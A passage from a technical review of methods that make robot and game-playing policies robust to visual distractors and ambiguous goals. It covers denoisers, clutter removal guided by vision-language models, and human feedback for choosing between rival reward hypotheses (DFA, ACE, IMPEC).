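The theorem assumes that clutter destroys no information, meaning that two different clean images never become the same cluttered image. The occlusion test breaks this assumption by hiding a random quarter of each image. If the ball is in the hidden part, the camera image is the same wherever the ball is within it, so no function of that image alone can recover the ball's position.

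SCMA still averaged 895 in this test with rewards. The policy probably helped, because it came from Dreamer, a predecessor of DreamerV3 that combines information from many images over time. A leg hidden in one frame may be visible in the next, so the policy can tolerate a wrong guess in a single restored image. The result is good evidence that SCMA can work under brief occlusion, but the theorem doesn't explain it. An object that stays hidden for a whole episode would be much harder to handle.

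Video backgrounds also don't fit the theory perfectly. In the theory, each clean image has exactly one cluttered version, but the same pose of the walker can appear in front of many frames of a video. The second network can recreate the right frame only if the denoiser leaves some trace of it in the restored image. The recoverability loss therefore works somewhat against removing the background, although SCMA's scores show that this conflict need not be serious.

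### The cost of adaptation

In DMControl, Zhou and colleagues trained the policy and world model for 1 million steps in the clean environment. They then adapted with SCMA for 100,000 steps in most of the changed environments and 400,000 on video_hard. On simulated robot-arm tasks, they used 500,000 steps for training and another 500,000 for adaptation.

Adaptation usually needed fewer steps than this. The table shows how long SCMA took to reach 90% of its final return on video_hard, using one high-end consumer graphics card.

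| Task | Episodes | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Walker standing | 10 | 0.17 |
| Walker walking | 40 | 1.3 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 40 | 1.3 |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 170 | 6.1 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 180 | 6.6 |

Three of the five tasks needed at most 40,000 of the full 400,000 steps, or 40 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The two slowest tasks involve a thin pole and a small ball, which fits the pixel-count explanation. All these runs used rewards. A physical robot would have to attempt the task dozens or hundreds of times while performing badly, and someone would have to measure its reward and reset it after each attempt.

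### Reusing a denoiser

Training a denoiser is easier to justify if it can serve several tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested this with the walker on video_hard. A denoiser trained on walking scored 956 when used for standing, about the same as the 953 from one trained on standing. But when they used the standing denoiser for walking, it scored 652, down from 722 with the walking denoiser. These tasks share a body, a camera and a type of background, so the results are weak evidence about reuse on a different robot.

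A denoiser can also work with a policy other than the one that collected its training images. Zhou and colleagues trained a denoiser on occluded images collected by a Dreamer policy, then used it to clean the input to a policy trained with SGQN, a method for making policies resistant to distractors. SGQN performs well under many visual changes but poorly under occlusion.

| Task with a quarter of the image hidden | SGQN alone | SGQN with the denoiser | Dreamer with the denoiser |
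|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a ball in a cup | 642 | 775 | 899 |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 127 | 337 | 779 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 117 | 133 | 920 |
| Walker standing | 376 | 884 | 976 |
| Walker walking | 118 | 465 | 902 |
| Average | 276 | 519 | 895 |

The denoiser raised SGQN's average return by 88% without any change to the policy, but most of the improvement came from the walker. SGQN hardly improved at finger spinning, although the same approach brought Dreamer to a return of 920 on that task. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to Dreamer's use of past images, which makes it less sensitive to small denoising errors. Engineers should therefore test a borrowed denoiser with each policy that will use it.

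### Evidence from real robots

Zhou and colleagues also tried SCMA on recordings from a real robot. A person steered a two-armed Mobile ALOHA robot to grasp an apple, first in a normal setting and then with other fruit in the background, under blue light or under varying light. Zhou and colleagues trained an inverse dynamics model on the normal recordings. The table gives the model's mean squared error, which was 2.86 in the normal setting.

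| Change | Error on original images | Error on restored images | Share of the added error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other fruit in the background | 3.75 | 3.52 | 26% |
| Blue light | 3.83 | 3.73 | 10% |
| Varying light | 3.22 | 3.10 | 33% |

SCMA helped in all three settings, but it removed at most a third of the error the changes had added. The test measured only action prediction, and the robot never acted on the restored images. In closed-loop control, where each action affects the next image, a small error can push the robot into positions that lead to larger errors, or the policy can correct it.

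ACO-MoE provides the closed-loop evidence that SCMA lacks, although it solves an easier problem. Fang and colleagues recorded 193 demonstrations on a real robot arm, corrupted the images artificially, and trained ACO-MoE to recover the originals. It therefore learned from exact pairs of corrupted and clean images, but its designers had to choose the kinds of corruption in advance. The repaired images went to a VLA trained on the same demonstrations.

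The arm had to put a cube in a box or a cup on a coaster, with 20 attempts per task in each condition. With artificial motion blur, repairing the images raised successes across the two tasks from 3 of 40 to 35 of 40. In a darkened room with added image noise, it raised them from 0 to 33. Repair took 1.3 milliseconds per step, about 1% of the time the VLA needed to choose its actions, and did not reduce success on clean images.

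Before these trials, Fang and colleagues compared the VLA's predicted actions on clean and corrupted recordings, much as Zhou and colleagues did with their inverse dynamics model. Rain, snow, haze, noise and image compression barely changed the VLA's errors, so Fang and colleagues chose blur and low light for the closed-loop tests. Action prediction is a sensible way to choose test conditions, but prediction errors are a poor substitute for success rates. The most severe artificial low light more than doubled the VLA's errors on recordings, yet at a slightly lower severity the arm still succeeded in at least 8 of 10 attempts without repair.

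## Selecting relevant objects with an instruction and a vision-language model

SCMA's denoiser has to be trained in the target environment before it is useful, and Zhou and colleagues found that without rewards it tends to lose small but important objects. An instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate" can immediately provide some of the missing information about which objects matter. Several methods use the instruction to choose what the policy sees, and they follow roughly the same procedure.

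1. Read the instruction and sort the objects in the scene into relevant and irrelevant. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, often does the sorting.
2. Find the pixels that each object covers, using a segmentation model.
3. Cover the irrelevant objects, usually by inpainting, which fills a region with plausible background.
4. Pass the edited image and the instruction to the unchanged policy.

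This approach needs no training and no access to the policy's weights, whereas T³VF updates some of a model's learned inputs and reward-based methods can update a VLA's weights. The risk is that the policy acts on an inaccurate image of the scene, such as one that omits a pot that is still on the table.

### Editing only what influences the policy

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduced BYOVLA (Bring Your Own VLA), which edits an image region only if it is both irrelevant to the task and influential on the policy. GPT-4o, a VLM, receives the instruction, the first camera image and five worked examples, and lists the irrelevant objects and backgrounds. A segmentation model then locates them.

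To test whether an object influences the policy, BYOVLA blurs that object and compares the policy's actions before and after. This is the one-feature test from the diagnosis stage, run automatically on the robot. The sensitivity to region r is

Δ(r) = (1/KT) Σ ‖p − p̃‖

where p is a movement of the gripper that the policy chooses from the original image, p̃ is the corresponding movement from the blurred one, T is the number of steps the policy plans ahead, and K is the number of times the system samples a plan. If Δ(r) is at least 2 mm, BYOVLA inpaints the object. For example, suppose the policy plans to move 10 mm forward. If blurring an orange adds a sideways movement of 3 mm, the system removes the orange. If blurring a cup adds only 1 mm, the cup stays. Backgrounds get random noise instead of a blur and a threshold of 1 mm, and the system recolours them until the sensitivity falls below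 it.

Hancock and colleagues first estimated the threshold at 5 mm by computing sensitivities in 60 scenes from BridgeData V2, a collection of robot demonstrations, then lowered it to 2 mm after a few trials in their own toy kitchen. Some policies also choose actions partly at random, so two plans from the same image can differ. An engineer can measure that difference first and set the threshold above it.

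The BYOVLA experiments used a real WidowX arm and two VLAs. One of them, Octo, had to put a carrot on a yellow plate, and succeeded in 67% of attempts in a tidy scene. Adding an orange, a towel, a knife, a cup and a donut lowered its success rate by 40 percentage points, to about 27%. In 30 attempts with BYOVLA, Octo matched its original success rate despite the added objects. When the scene had yellow tiles in the background instead of extra objects, BYOVLA raised the success rate by about 25 points.

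OpenVLA's task was to put an eggplant in a pot. It succeeded every time in the tidy scene, but its success rate fell by 40 percentage points when the scene changed. BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 of those points, which is only three or four more successes in the 15 attempts per condition. GPT-4o often failed to list the pot lids on the stove, which probably explains part of the remaining gap.

Hancock and colleagues also tried removing every object that GPT-4o labeled irrelevant, without the sensitivity test, but this did not restore Octo's performance. In one attempt, the robot succeeded when BYOVLA erased the towel, the orange and the donut, but failed when the system also erased the knife and the cup. Octo had trained on cluttered kitchens, so a heavily inpainted image may have resembled its training data less than a cluttered one did. But with OpenVLA, removal helped about equally with and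 without the sensitivity test, so the evidence for selective editing comes mostly from one policy and one task.

The test compares only changes in the gripper's position, so it misses changes in the gripper's rotation and in whether it opens or closes. Closing the gripper too early was one of the most common failures in these experiments, and an object that causes only this error would pass the test and stay in the image.

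### Removing everything the instruction does not call for

*Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, CGVD, that removes clutter from the image without the sensitivity test. CGVD uses fixed rules to extract the object to move and the place to put it from the instruction. For "put spoon on towel", the spoon, the towel and the robot form a safe set that must stay visible. A second list names kinds of object that may appear as clutter, such as forks and spatulas, and CGVD inpaints any it finds.

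A segmentation model may label a spatula as a spoon, and it may also label the real spoon as a spatula, in which case CGVD could erase the target. To prevent this, CGVD compares the two labels. If the model's confidence that an object is a spoon is s, and its highest confidence that the same object is clutter is c, the object's score is

(1 + s − c) · s

A spatula with s = 0.6 and c = 0.9 scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A spoon with s = 0.8 and c = 0.3 scores 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so CGVD keeps the spoon. CGVD also leaves a margin around everything in the safe set, so that inpainting a nearby fork doesn't paint over part of the spoon.

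In simulation with 18 similar-looking distractors, the VLA π₀ put the spoon on the towel in 43.0% of attempts without CGVD and 77.5% with it. Song and colleagues then tested versions of CGVD with parts removed, running 200 attempts for each version.

| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| π₀ alone | 43.0 |
| Full CGVD | 77.5 |
| Average colour instead of inpainting | 56.5 |
| No comparison of spoon and clutter labels | 65.0 |
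| No protection of the robot's own pixels | 73.0 |

Filling the gaps with a flat colour caused the biggest loss. Song and colleagues think the unnatural edges disrupted the policy's vision. A flat fill works for ACO-MoE because its policies trained on images with flat backgrounds, so the fill should resemble the policy's training images.

Removing clutter reduced success on another task, putting a carrot on a plate. π₀ and a second VLA, GR00T, did slightly better with a moderate number of extra objects, and consistently worse with CGVD than with no editing. Song and colleagues suggest that both policies had trained on cluttered scenes and used the clutter to orient themselves. Like the Octo result, this suggests that an object irrelevant to the task can still help a particular policy.

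CGVD creates one clean background at the start and reuses it, so the background no longer matches the table if a distractor moves later. The method also relied on the simulator for an exact outline of the robot, which a real robot would have to estimate.

### Moving the distractors instead of hiding them

StageCraft changes the scene itself. Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *StageCraft*, have the robot pick up troublesome objects and put them in a bin before the policy starts. They choose which objects to move from the policy's own record:

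1. Run the policy several times with different sets of objects on the table, and record whether each attempt succeeded.
2. Have a VLM group the attempts by the objects present and calculate a success rate for each group.
3. Keep the groups with the highest success rate.
4. In a new scene, choose the largest of these groups whose objects are all present, and move everything else.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts on a tidy table, 9 of 10 with a mug added, and 4 of 10 with a mug and a toy. If the new scene contains a mug, a toy and a cloth, the robot leaves the mug and removes the toy. It also removes the cloth, because the policy has no recorded success with a cloth present.

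On three real tasks with two VLAs, StageCraft raised average success by 40 percentage points, using 10 recorded attempts and 15 test attempts. It intervened less when the policy was stronger. In a simulated cup-picking task with three distractors, it moved an average of 1.14 objects for a policy trained on 250 demonstrations and raised its success from 85% to 98%. For a policy trained on 50 demonstrations, it moved an average of 3.09 objects and raised success from 0% to 66%.

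A short record of attempts can mislead the system. The weaker policy succeeded in only 21% of attempts with two distractors, but if the record contains only one attempt and it happened to succeed, those distractors look harmless. In a separate test, increasing the record from 1 to 20 attempts per scene raised the success rate with three distractors from 49% to 54%.

The three methods differ greatly in how much time they add.

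| Method | How it decides what to keep | What it does with the rest | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOVLA | VLM's list and a sensitivity test | Inpaints objects that influence the policy | Under 3 s for the VLM, about 2 s for the other steps |
| CGVD | Instruction and a list of likely clutter | Inpaints listed clutter | 4.9 s at the start, then 0.1 s per step |
| StageCraft | Record of earlier attempts | Moves it to a bin | About 200 s per attempt |

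CGVD adds 0.1 seconds to each step, which makes π₀ about a third slower, at 421 milliseconds per action instead of 317. BYOVLA's full procedure is too slow to repeat at every step, since Octo alone chooses actions 13 times a second. Hancock and colleagues usually ran the sensitivity test only once, and found no benefit from repeating it in their static scenes. StageCraft takes 200 seconds, which might be acceptable before a long job but would be hard to justify before picking up each cup.

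### Correcting the selection with feedback

If a VLM wrongly classifies an object as irrelevant, BYOVLA cannot learn from the resulting failure. *Focus-Then-Reuse* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains an object selector that combines a VLM's prior judgement with feedback from the environment. The policy trained in simulation then acts on the selected objects without retraining. The earlier *Focus-Then-Decide* also selected from segmented objects but had to train its decision module on the selection.

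LAMDA-RL's *Focus-Then-Reuse* code repository covers eight DMControl tasks and three tasks with a Franka robot arm. An engineer first trains a policy in the clean environment with DrQ-v2, then runs the adaptation in the changed one. The code uses SAM 2 for segmentation and includes PPO, which presumably trains the selector.

Feedback can correct a wrong prior, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the task is to swing up a pole on a cart, and the VLM underestimates the pole's relevance, so the selector at first keeps the pole in only 20% of episodes. The return is 800 when the policy can see the pole and 100 when it can't, for an average of 0.2 × 800 + 0.8 × 100 = 240. Keeping the pole gives a return 560 above average and hiding it gives one 140 below, so reinforcement learning makes the selector keep the pole more often.

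The prior also affects how long adaptation takes. With a 20% chance of keeping the pole in each episode, the selector needs five episodes on average to do so once. At 1% it needs 100, and at zero, feedback can never correct the mistake. If the selector keeps each of two essential objects independently 20% of the time, it keeps both in only one episode in 25 on average. Wang and colleagues describe their adaptation as rapid, but whether it is fast enough for a physical robot depends on how many episodes it needs on a similar task.

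### When the edit hides an obstacle

Suppose the instruction is "put the carrot on the plate", and a pot 15 cm tall stands between them. The policy carries the carrot 10 cm above the table when the path is clear and 20 cm above it when it sees a pot in the way. The pot is therefore relevant to the task, but the instruction doesn't mention it, so a system that keeps only the named objects erases it. The policy then sees a clear table, carries the carrot at 10 cm and hits the pot.

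BYOVLA's sensitivity test does little to prevent this failure. After GPT-4o lists the pot as irrelevant, the system erases it only if it influences the policy, but the pot does influence a policy that has learned to avoid pots. The pot might survive if the test runs only at the start, when the policy is still reaching for the carrot and the pot doesn't yet affect its actions. The policy is also bound to be sensitive to the carrot, its target, so if GPT-4o wrongly lists the carrot as irrelevant, BYOVLA will probably erase it.

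CGVD protects the named objects much better, but it has no rule for unnamed obstacles. The pot stays visible only if pots are not on the list of likely clutter. An engineer could add known obstacles to the safe set, but would have to anticipate them.

The published success rates are weak evidence about this danger because Hancock and colleagues deliberately chose distractors that didn't affect the path the robot had to take, and Song and colleagues measured only success. *Distracted Robot* (2025) tests five VLAs in cluttered scenes and reports the collision rate alongside the success rate, counting any contact with a distractor as a collision. This test is more revealing because a robot can complete its task and still knock over another object.

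StageCraft avoids the mismatch between image and table because it physically moves the pot. It can fail in other ways, for example if the pot is too heavy to lift or the robot hits something while clearing the table. Its record also includes only whether each attempt ultimately succeeded, so if the robot often bumps the pot but still delivers the carrot, StageCraft may leave the pot where it is.

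Focus-Then-Reuse can learn to keep the pot visible if hitting it lowers the reward. If the reward depends only on where the carrot ends up, a bump that doesn't affect the carrot's final position gives the method no signal to keep the pot visible. The policy must also already know how to avoid a pot, because restoring an object to the image doesn't teach the policy how to respond to it.

*VLM-Focus* (Liao, Holladay and colleagues, 2026) addresses obstacles more directly. It counts an object as relevant if it matters to the goal, blocks a motion, or will move as a result of one. If a planner finds no solution or a controller fails, the system sends a description of the failure back to the VLM, which can restore objects it had removed. With a conventional motion planner, VLM-Focus removes objects only from the list of things the robot may move. The planner still checks for collisions with everything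 in the scene, so it would route the carrot over the pot even if the VLM had labeled the pot irrelevant.

That protection comes from the planner, and a VLA has no equivalent. When Liao and colleagues use VLM-Focus with π₀, they remove irrelevant objects from the image, much as CGVD does. Feedback after a failed attempt may restore the pot to the image for the next attempt, but the robot may already have hit it. An engineer can add a safeguard that checks each movement against the unedited scene, for instance with a depth camera, and stops the arm before contact.

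Asking the VLM to list obstacles as well may not be enough. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) found that VLMs often describe a wall, a doorway or furniture correctly but fail to connect it to possible contact with the robot's body. In one type of error, a wall filled the view of the arm's camera during a collision, and the model dismissed the danger because the robot's body was behind the camera. The models also raised false alarms about people who were close but not in the robot's path. The paper tested collision recognition rather than image editing, but both tasks depend on judging where the robot's body will go.

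### Does the instruction settle what is relevant?

The pot shows that an instruction can be clear to a person and still omit something the robot must take into account. Instructions can also be too coarse. In *Towards Fine-Grained Object Manipulation* (2026), policies succeeded in 66% to 93% of attempts when only the target object was present. One earlier policy, which recognises objects by category, also coped well with ordinary distractors. When the researchers added objects similar to the target, that policy and two others succeeded in only 13% to 50% of attempts, because the category no longer identified the right object.

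A more precise instruction helps only if the system can use the extra detail. Song and colleagues placed up to four other objects of the same category but with different properties on the tabletop. They tried a simple instruction that referred to a "green spoon" and a complex one that referred to a "spoon with green handle". The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Similar objects added | Simple, π₀ | Simple, CGVD | Complex, π₀ | Complex, CGVD |
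|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 90 | 85 | 87 |
| 1 | 80 | 78 | 74 | 69 |
| 2 | 73 | 87 | 69 | 77 |
| 3 | 68 | 75 | 64 | 74 |
| 4 | 75 | 87 | 57 | 73 |

With four similar objects, CGVD recovered 16 of the 28 points that π₀ had lost under the complex instruction. With only one similar object, it lowered success under both instructions. Each figure is an average over 200 attempts, so a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance, but the 16-point gain is probably real.

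Even when the necessary information is available, a VLM may not use it well. *Dive into the Scene* argues that models cannot reliably distinguish relevant objects from distractors, and that picking out the important objects in a single step is ineffective because it requires a deep understanding of the scene. Its method first maps the objects and their relations, then works through smaller questions about them. Pangaonkar and colleagues gave a VLM the recorded attempts and asked it to remove as few distractors as possible, but did not spell out StageCraft's rules for comparing groups of objects. In 12 of the 25 episodes they examined, the VLM removed the cup the robot needed.

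The rules make such mistakes much less likely, because the cup is present in every successful attempt. If the VLM follows the rules correctly and the record includes successes with all the relevant objects, StageCraft never removes an object the task requires. The best VLM tested followed the rules correctly 95% of the time, while older ones often failed to recognise the same object across attempts.

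However, an object that is always present looks relevant whether or not it matters. The grey disposal bin stood on the table in every recorded attempt, and StageCraft consistently classified it as relevant to stacking cups and serving bread. Keeping the bin does little harm, but the recorded attempts give no way to tell whether the bin or the cup matters to the task, just as CoinRun's training levels gave no way to tell whether the coin or the wall mattered.

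Before trusting an edit, an engineer can test in a simulator whether the instruction is sufficient for a particular job. The engineer removes each object the system would erase from the simulated scene, not just from the image, and checks whether the best action changes, for example by comparing the paths a planner finds with and without the object. If the path changes, as it would with the pot, the object has to stay visible. If the path stays the same but the policy does worse on the edited image, as with the carrot and the plate in the CGVD tests, the object is irrelevant to the task and the edit causes the drop in performance.

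## Resolving ambiguous relevance with human feedback or new hypotheses

When two features always agree in training, as the coin and the wall did in CoinRun, unlabelled observations can't show which one the designer meant. An instruction doesn't always help. For example, "get my mug" leaves open whether a glass cup counts. The missing information must come from a person or from a rule the engineer adopts in advance. Two methods from 2023 address this problem. Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation (DFA) asks the user whether a particular property of an object should matter. The Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) constructs two competing versions of the goal, then either chooses between them using one answer from a person or combines them by a fixed rule.

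### How DFA finds the question to ask

People are poor at guessing why a policy failed. In a pilot study from *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023), none of the five participants identified the task-relevant properties better than chance. Two listed too many because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three listed too few because they had trouble imagining scenes other than the one in front of them.

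DFA reduces the problem to one question about a concept, meaning a nameable property such as an object's colour, shape or presence. It needs a list of concepts that might change and an image editor that can change them.

1. Run the policy in the target environment and ask the user whether it succeeded.
2. If it failed, have the user demonstrate the task once in the same scene.
3. Search for the smallest edit to the scene that would have made the policy act as the user did.
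4. Show the user the policy's behaviour in the original and edited scenes, and ask whether the edited concept should matter.
5. If it shouldn't, copy the demonstration with every other value of that concept, leaving the actions unchanged. Fine-tune the policy on the original and the copies.

The search in step 3 has this objective:

minimise Σ 1[Φ(s)_ij ≠ Φ(s^cf)_ij], such that |a_t^cf − a_t^h| < ε at every step t

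Here s is the scene where the policy failed, and s^cf is the edited (counterfactual) scene. Φ lists the value of each concept j for each object i, so the sum counts the edited concepts. The policy's action in the edited scene is a_t^cf, the user's action is a_t^h, and ε is the largest difference allowed between them.

DFA reverses the one-feature test by starting with the desired actions and looking for the feature. In step 4, the user then says whether the policy should rely on that feature, which the test can't show.

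### An example with colour

Suppose a policy has learned to walk to a red goal. In the target environment, the goal is blue and a green object stands out of the way. The policy wanders off, so the user demonstrates walking to the blue goal. With ε = 0.2, the search might give these results.

| Edit | Concepts changed | Largest difference from the user's actions | Within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.9 | No |
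| Make the goal yellow | 1 | 0.8 | No |
| Remove the green object | 1 | 0.9 | No |
| Make the goal red | 1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Make the goal red and remove the green object | 2 | 0.1 | Yes |

The smallest edit that works is to make the goal red, so the system asks whether the goal's colour should matter. A user who wants the robot to reach any goal says no. DFA then copies the demonstration with red, green and yellow goals, so the policy trains on four demonstrations with identical actions. A user who wants only blue goals says yes, and the policy trains only on the original demonstration. If this user says no by mistake, the copies teach the robot to walk to goals of the wrong colour.

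The search can also fail when the user demonstrates a different route from the one the policy would take. If the user walks around an obstacle on the left and the policy would have gone right, the user's actions differ from the policy's even when the goal is red, so no edit passes. Peng and colleagues suggest that a measure comparing whole trajectories could replace the step-by-step one.

### What DFA's user study found

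Peng and colleagues tested DFA in three simulated domains, with policies that received only images. In 2D Navigation, an agent moves to a coloured goal. In Minigrid, it picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. In VIMA, a robot arm puts one object on another, and the objects come in 29 shapes and 81 colours.

Twenty people gave 240 responses to 12 tasks, identifying which concept had caused a failure and whether it should matter. They identified the concept more accurately after seeing a counterfactual than after seeing the failure alone (p < 0.001 in every domain), and the difference was largest in VIMA. The paper calls the comparison between-subject but describes showing the failure first and the counterfactual next. If the same people answered both times, some of the improvement could come from a second try. An ideal demonstrator supplied the demonstrations, so the study didn't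 test how well the search works with ordinary users' movements.

When the concept mattered to the assigned task, people said so 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, DFA would train the policy to ignore something the user cares about. The fine-tuning experiments don't measure the effect of these errors, because they cover only changes irrelevant to the task.

In those experiments, Peng and colleagues compared varying concepts at random, varying the right concept at the rate people had identified it, and always varying the right concept. More accurate feedback led to better policies. They report the results only as graphs and don't state how many demonstrations DFA saves, but the number of possible variations gives an upper limit. In VIMA, one demonstration can stand in for 81 if an object's colour is irrelevant, and for 29 × 81 = 2,349 if its shape is irrelevant too. MIT EECS's *A faster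 way to teach a robot* similarly describes turning one demonstration with a mug into demonstrations with thousands of mugs. The real saving is probably much smaller, since a policy may learn to ignore colour after seeing only a few colours.

DFA's search takes a lot of computation because it tries edits exhaustively. With four objects in VIMA, there are 4 × (28 + 80) = 432 ways to change one shape or colour, and 78,944 ways to change two. Peng and colleagues shorten the search by first checking whether an object's presence affects the policy, but they acknowledge that brute force may be impractical in cluttered scenes.

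### Rival goals in CoinRun

This form of DFA couldn't repair the CoinRun agent, because DFA's concepts don't include position. Peng and colleagues used a moved goal as an example of a failure that no available edit explains. ACE doesn't need a list of concepts, and Armstrong and colleagues applied it to CoinRun.

1. Train the agent with the coin at the right-hand end, and keep images of rewarded and unrewarded situations.
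2. Let the agent explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, moving mainly right, and save the first 50 steps of each. The agent receives no rewards.
3. Use the old and new images to produce two reward functions. Both fit the training rewards, but one (R₀) rewards reaching the right-hand end and the other (R₁) rewards reaching the coin.
4. Show a person an image that scores highly under each function, and ask which one shows success.
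5. Train the agent for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

The unrewarded images, which show the coin away from the wall, let ACE construct two distinct hypotheses, but the person's answer in step 4 selects the coin hypothesis. The images fit both hypotheses equally well, so ACE can't have chosen the coin by testing which hypothesis best accounts for the new data, as Kahn (2023) suggests in a *Fortune* article. Armstrong and colleagues say the agent will eventually make the choice itself, but leave this to later papers. They also say that ACE uses no new reward information, which is true of the game's own rewards, but the person's answer does give it one bit of information about the goal.

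| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) | Gain over baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: random choice of rightward moves | 55.50 | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13 | 3.63 |
| ACE without the person's answer | 65.42 | 9.92 |
| ACE with the person's answer | 71.70 | 16.20 |

The 3.63 that the paper gives for the standard agent is its gain over the baseline (59.13 − 55.50), not its success rate. Armstrong and colleagues get their more than fourfold improvement by comparing the gains of 16.20 and 3.63 points. ACE collected about 21% more coins than the standard agent.

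The agent's behaviour is better evidence that its goal changed. In the level where the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another level, the standard agent stayed on the left, apparently because of monsters near the coin, while the ACE agent jumped straight to it. ACE still missed the coin in 28.30% of levels. Without the score of an agent trained on the true reward in these levels, it is hard to say how many of those misses came from a lack of skill.

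The third agent in the table, which Armstrong and colleagues call prudent, maximises the average of R₀ and R₁. Averaging rewards works better than averaging actions. In the corridor example, the coin is on the left and the exit is on the right. An agent that averaged "go left" and "go right" would stand still, but one that averages the rewards can visit both places. The rule fails if the hypotheses conflict directly. In the paddle game, one translation of the colours gives +1 for catching an orange fruit and the other gives −1, so the average is zero and the agent has no reason to catch or avoid it.

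### Training two hypotheses to disagree

ACE was proprietary in 2023, so the CoinRun paper doesn't explain how it arrived at a hypothesis about coins. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, published a training loss for image and text classifiers. The network has two output heads, and both have to give the right answers on the labelled source data. On unlabelled target data, training pushes them to disagree, but only about the examples where they already disagree most:

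L_T = (1/k) Σ_A [ℓ(0 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(1 | x, θ₂)] + (1/k) Σ_B [ℓ(1 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(0 | x, θ₂)]

Here ℓ(y | x, θ) is the usual classification loss for a head with weights θ on input x with target label y. Set A contains the k examples with the highest probability that head 1 predicts "no" and head 2 predicts "yes", and set B contains the k examples with the highest probability of the reverse.

In CoinRun, for example, suppose each head predicts whether an image should be rewarded. For an image of the player touching a coin in mid-level, head 1 gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and head 2 gives it 0.6. The probability of "no, yes" is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and that of "yes, no" is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If 0.36 is among the k highest values, the image enters set A, and training moves head 1 towards "no" and head 2 towards "yes". A small initial difference between the heads can grow into two separate goals this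 way.

The engineer has to set k by assuming a minimum rate of disagreement. With 1,000 target images and an assumed minimum of 10%, each set contains 50 images. If the two goals disagree about only 20 images, the loss forces the heads to disagree on at least 80 where they should agree. Daniels and colleagues varied the true rate from 10% to 100% on six datasets. The version that assumed 10% was the best method when the true rate was 10%, and the version that assumed 50% was best at 50% and above but did poorly below that. They can estimate the rate from a jump in validation loss, but they used the correct answers to choose the threshold for detecting that jump.

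The loss worked well on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the type of bird usually matches the background. Accuracy in classifying the birds was 84.7% with ordinary training and 92.8% with ACE, and on the worst-performing combination of bird and background it rose from 51.1% to 70.9%. This version of the dataset includes some labelled photographs where the bird and background don't match, so its training data, unlike CoinRun's, provide some evidence of which feature matters.

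Similar methods also need outside information to choose a hypothesis. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee et al. train several hypotheses that fit the source data but differ on the target data, then select one using, for example, a few target labels. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that such methods are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data. In their 2025 comparison on six datasets, Daniels and colleagues used test labels to match heads to concepts. Their experiments therefore support the idea that a network can learn rival hypotheses from unlabelled data, but don't show that it can choose between them or include a control task.

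### What each method assumes

DFA relies on someone being able to name and edit the relevant concept, and on the user answering carefully. Instead of a list of concepts, ACE needs an assumption about how often the hypotheses disagree and a way to choose between them, such as asking a person, using a few labels or averaging the rewards. The judgement is also easier for a person to make, because they can recognise success in a picture without knowing why the policy failed.

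But a picture can leave the hypothesis ambiguous. Trinh and colleagues found that the coin was on a ledge in a sizable share of their moved-coin data. If R₁ had learned to reward standing on a ledge, an image of the player touching a coin on a ledge would look like success, and the person would approve the wrong goal. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that their heads can disagree based on unrelated features. An engineer can reduce this risk by showing the person several high-scoring images from different levels.

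A person can also help by demonstrating the right action, but this resolves the ambiguity about the goal only if the policy learns from the demonstration. In Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun tests, an expert policy took over but left the agent's weights unchanged, so the agent would need the expert again in the next level.

If an accurate reward function is available before deployment, an engineer can try to remove the ambiguity during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy against an adversary that searches for levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. In the main example, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. If the mouse learns to run to the corner, the adversary moves the cheese. The paper proves that this objective, optimised well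 enough, prevents the wrong goal from causing a large loss on any level the adversary can choose. In experiments, the training methods were more robust than standard training but sometimes still produced the wrong goal. The approach needs levels that separate the two goals, with correct rewards in those levels, and CoinRun's training had no such levels.

### Choosing better questions

A person's answers are more useful if the system asks about cases where the hypotheses differ. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, learn a reward function by asking people which of two recorded attempts is better. In one of their grid worlds, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In recordings where the agent walks to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success, so a network may learn to reward calm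 water. An attempt that stops somewhere else would expose the mistake, because the water would be calm even though the agent hadn't reached the goal.

IMPEC selects the attempt whose ranking should be most informative about the reward function, then inserts it into a ranked list. Placing a new attempt among 15 others takes about four comparisons, but its position implies 15 preferences. On a task with lava, average return rose from 8.70 with standard preference learning to 17.65, while on a task that required fetching a key it rose only from 10.60 to 11.52. With five runs per task, the statistical evidence is modest. IMPEC can only use rankings of attempts in its dataset, so it can't separate two goals that coincide in every recording.

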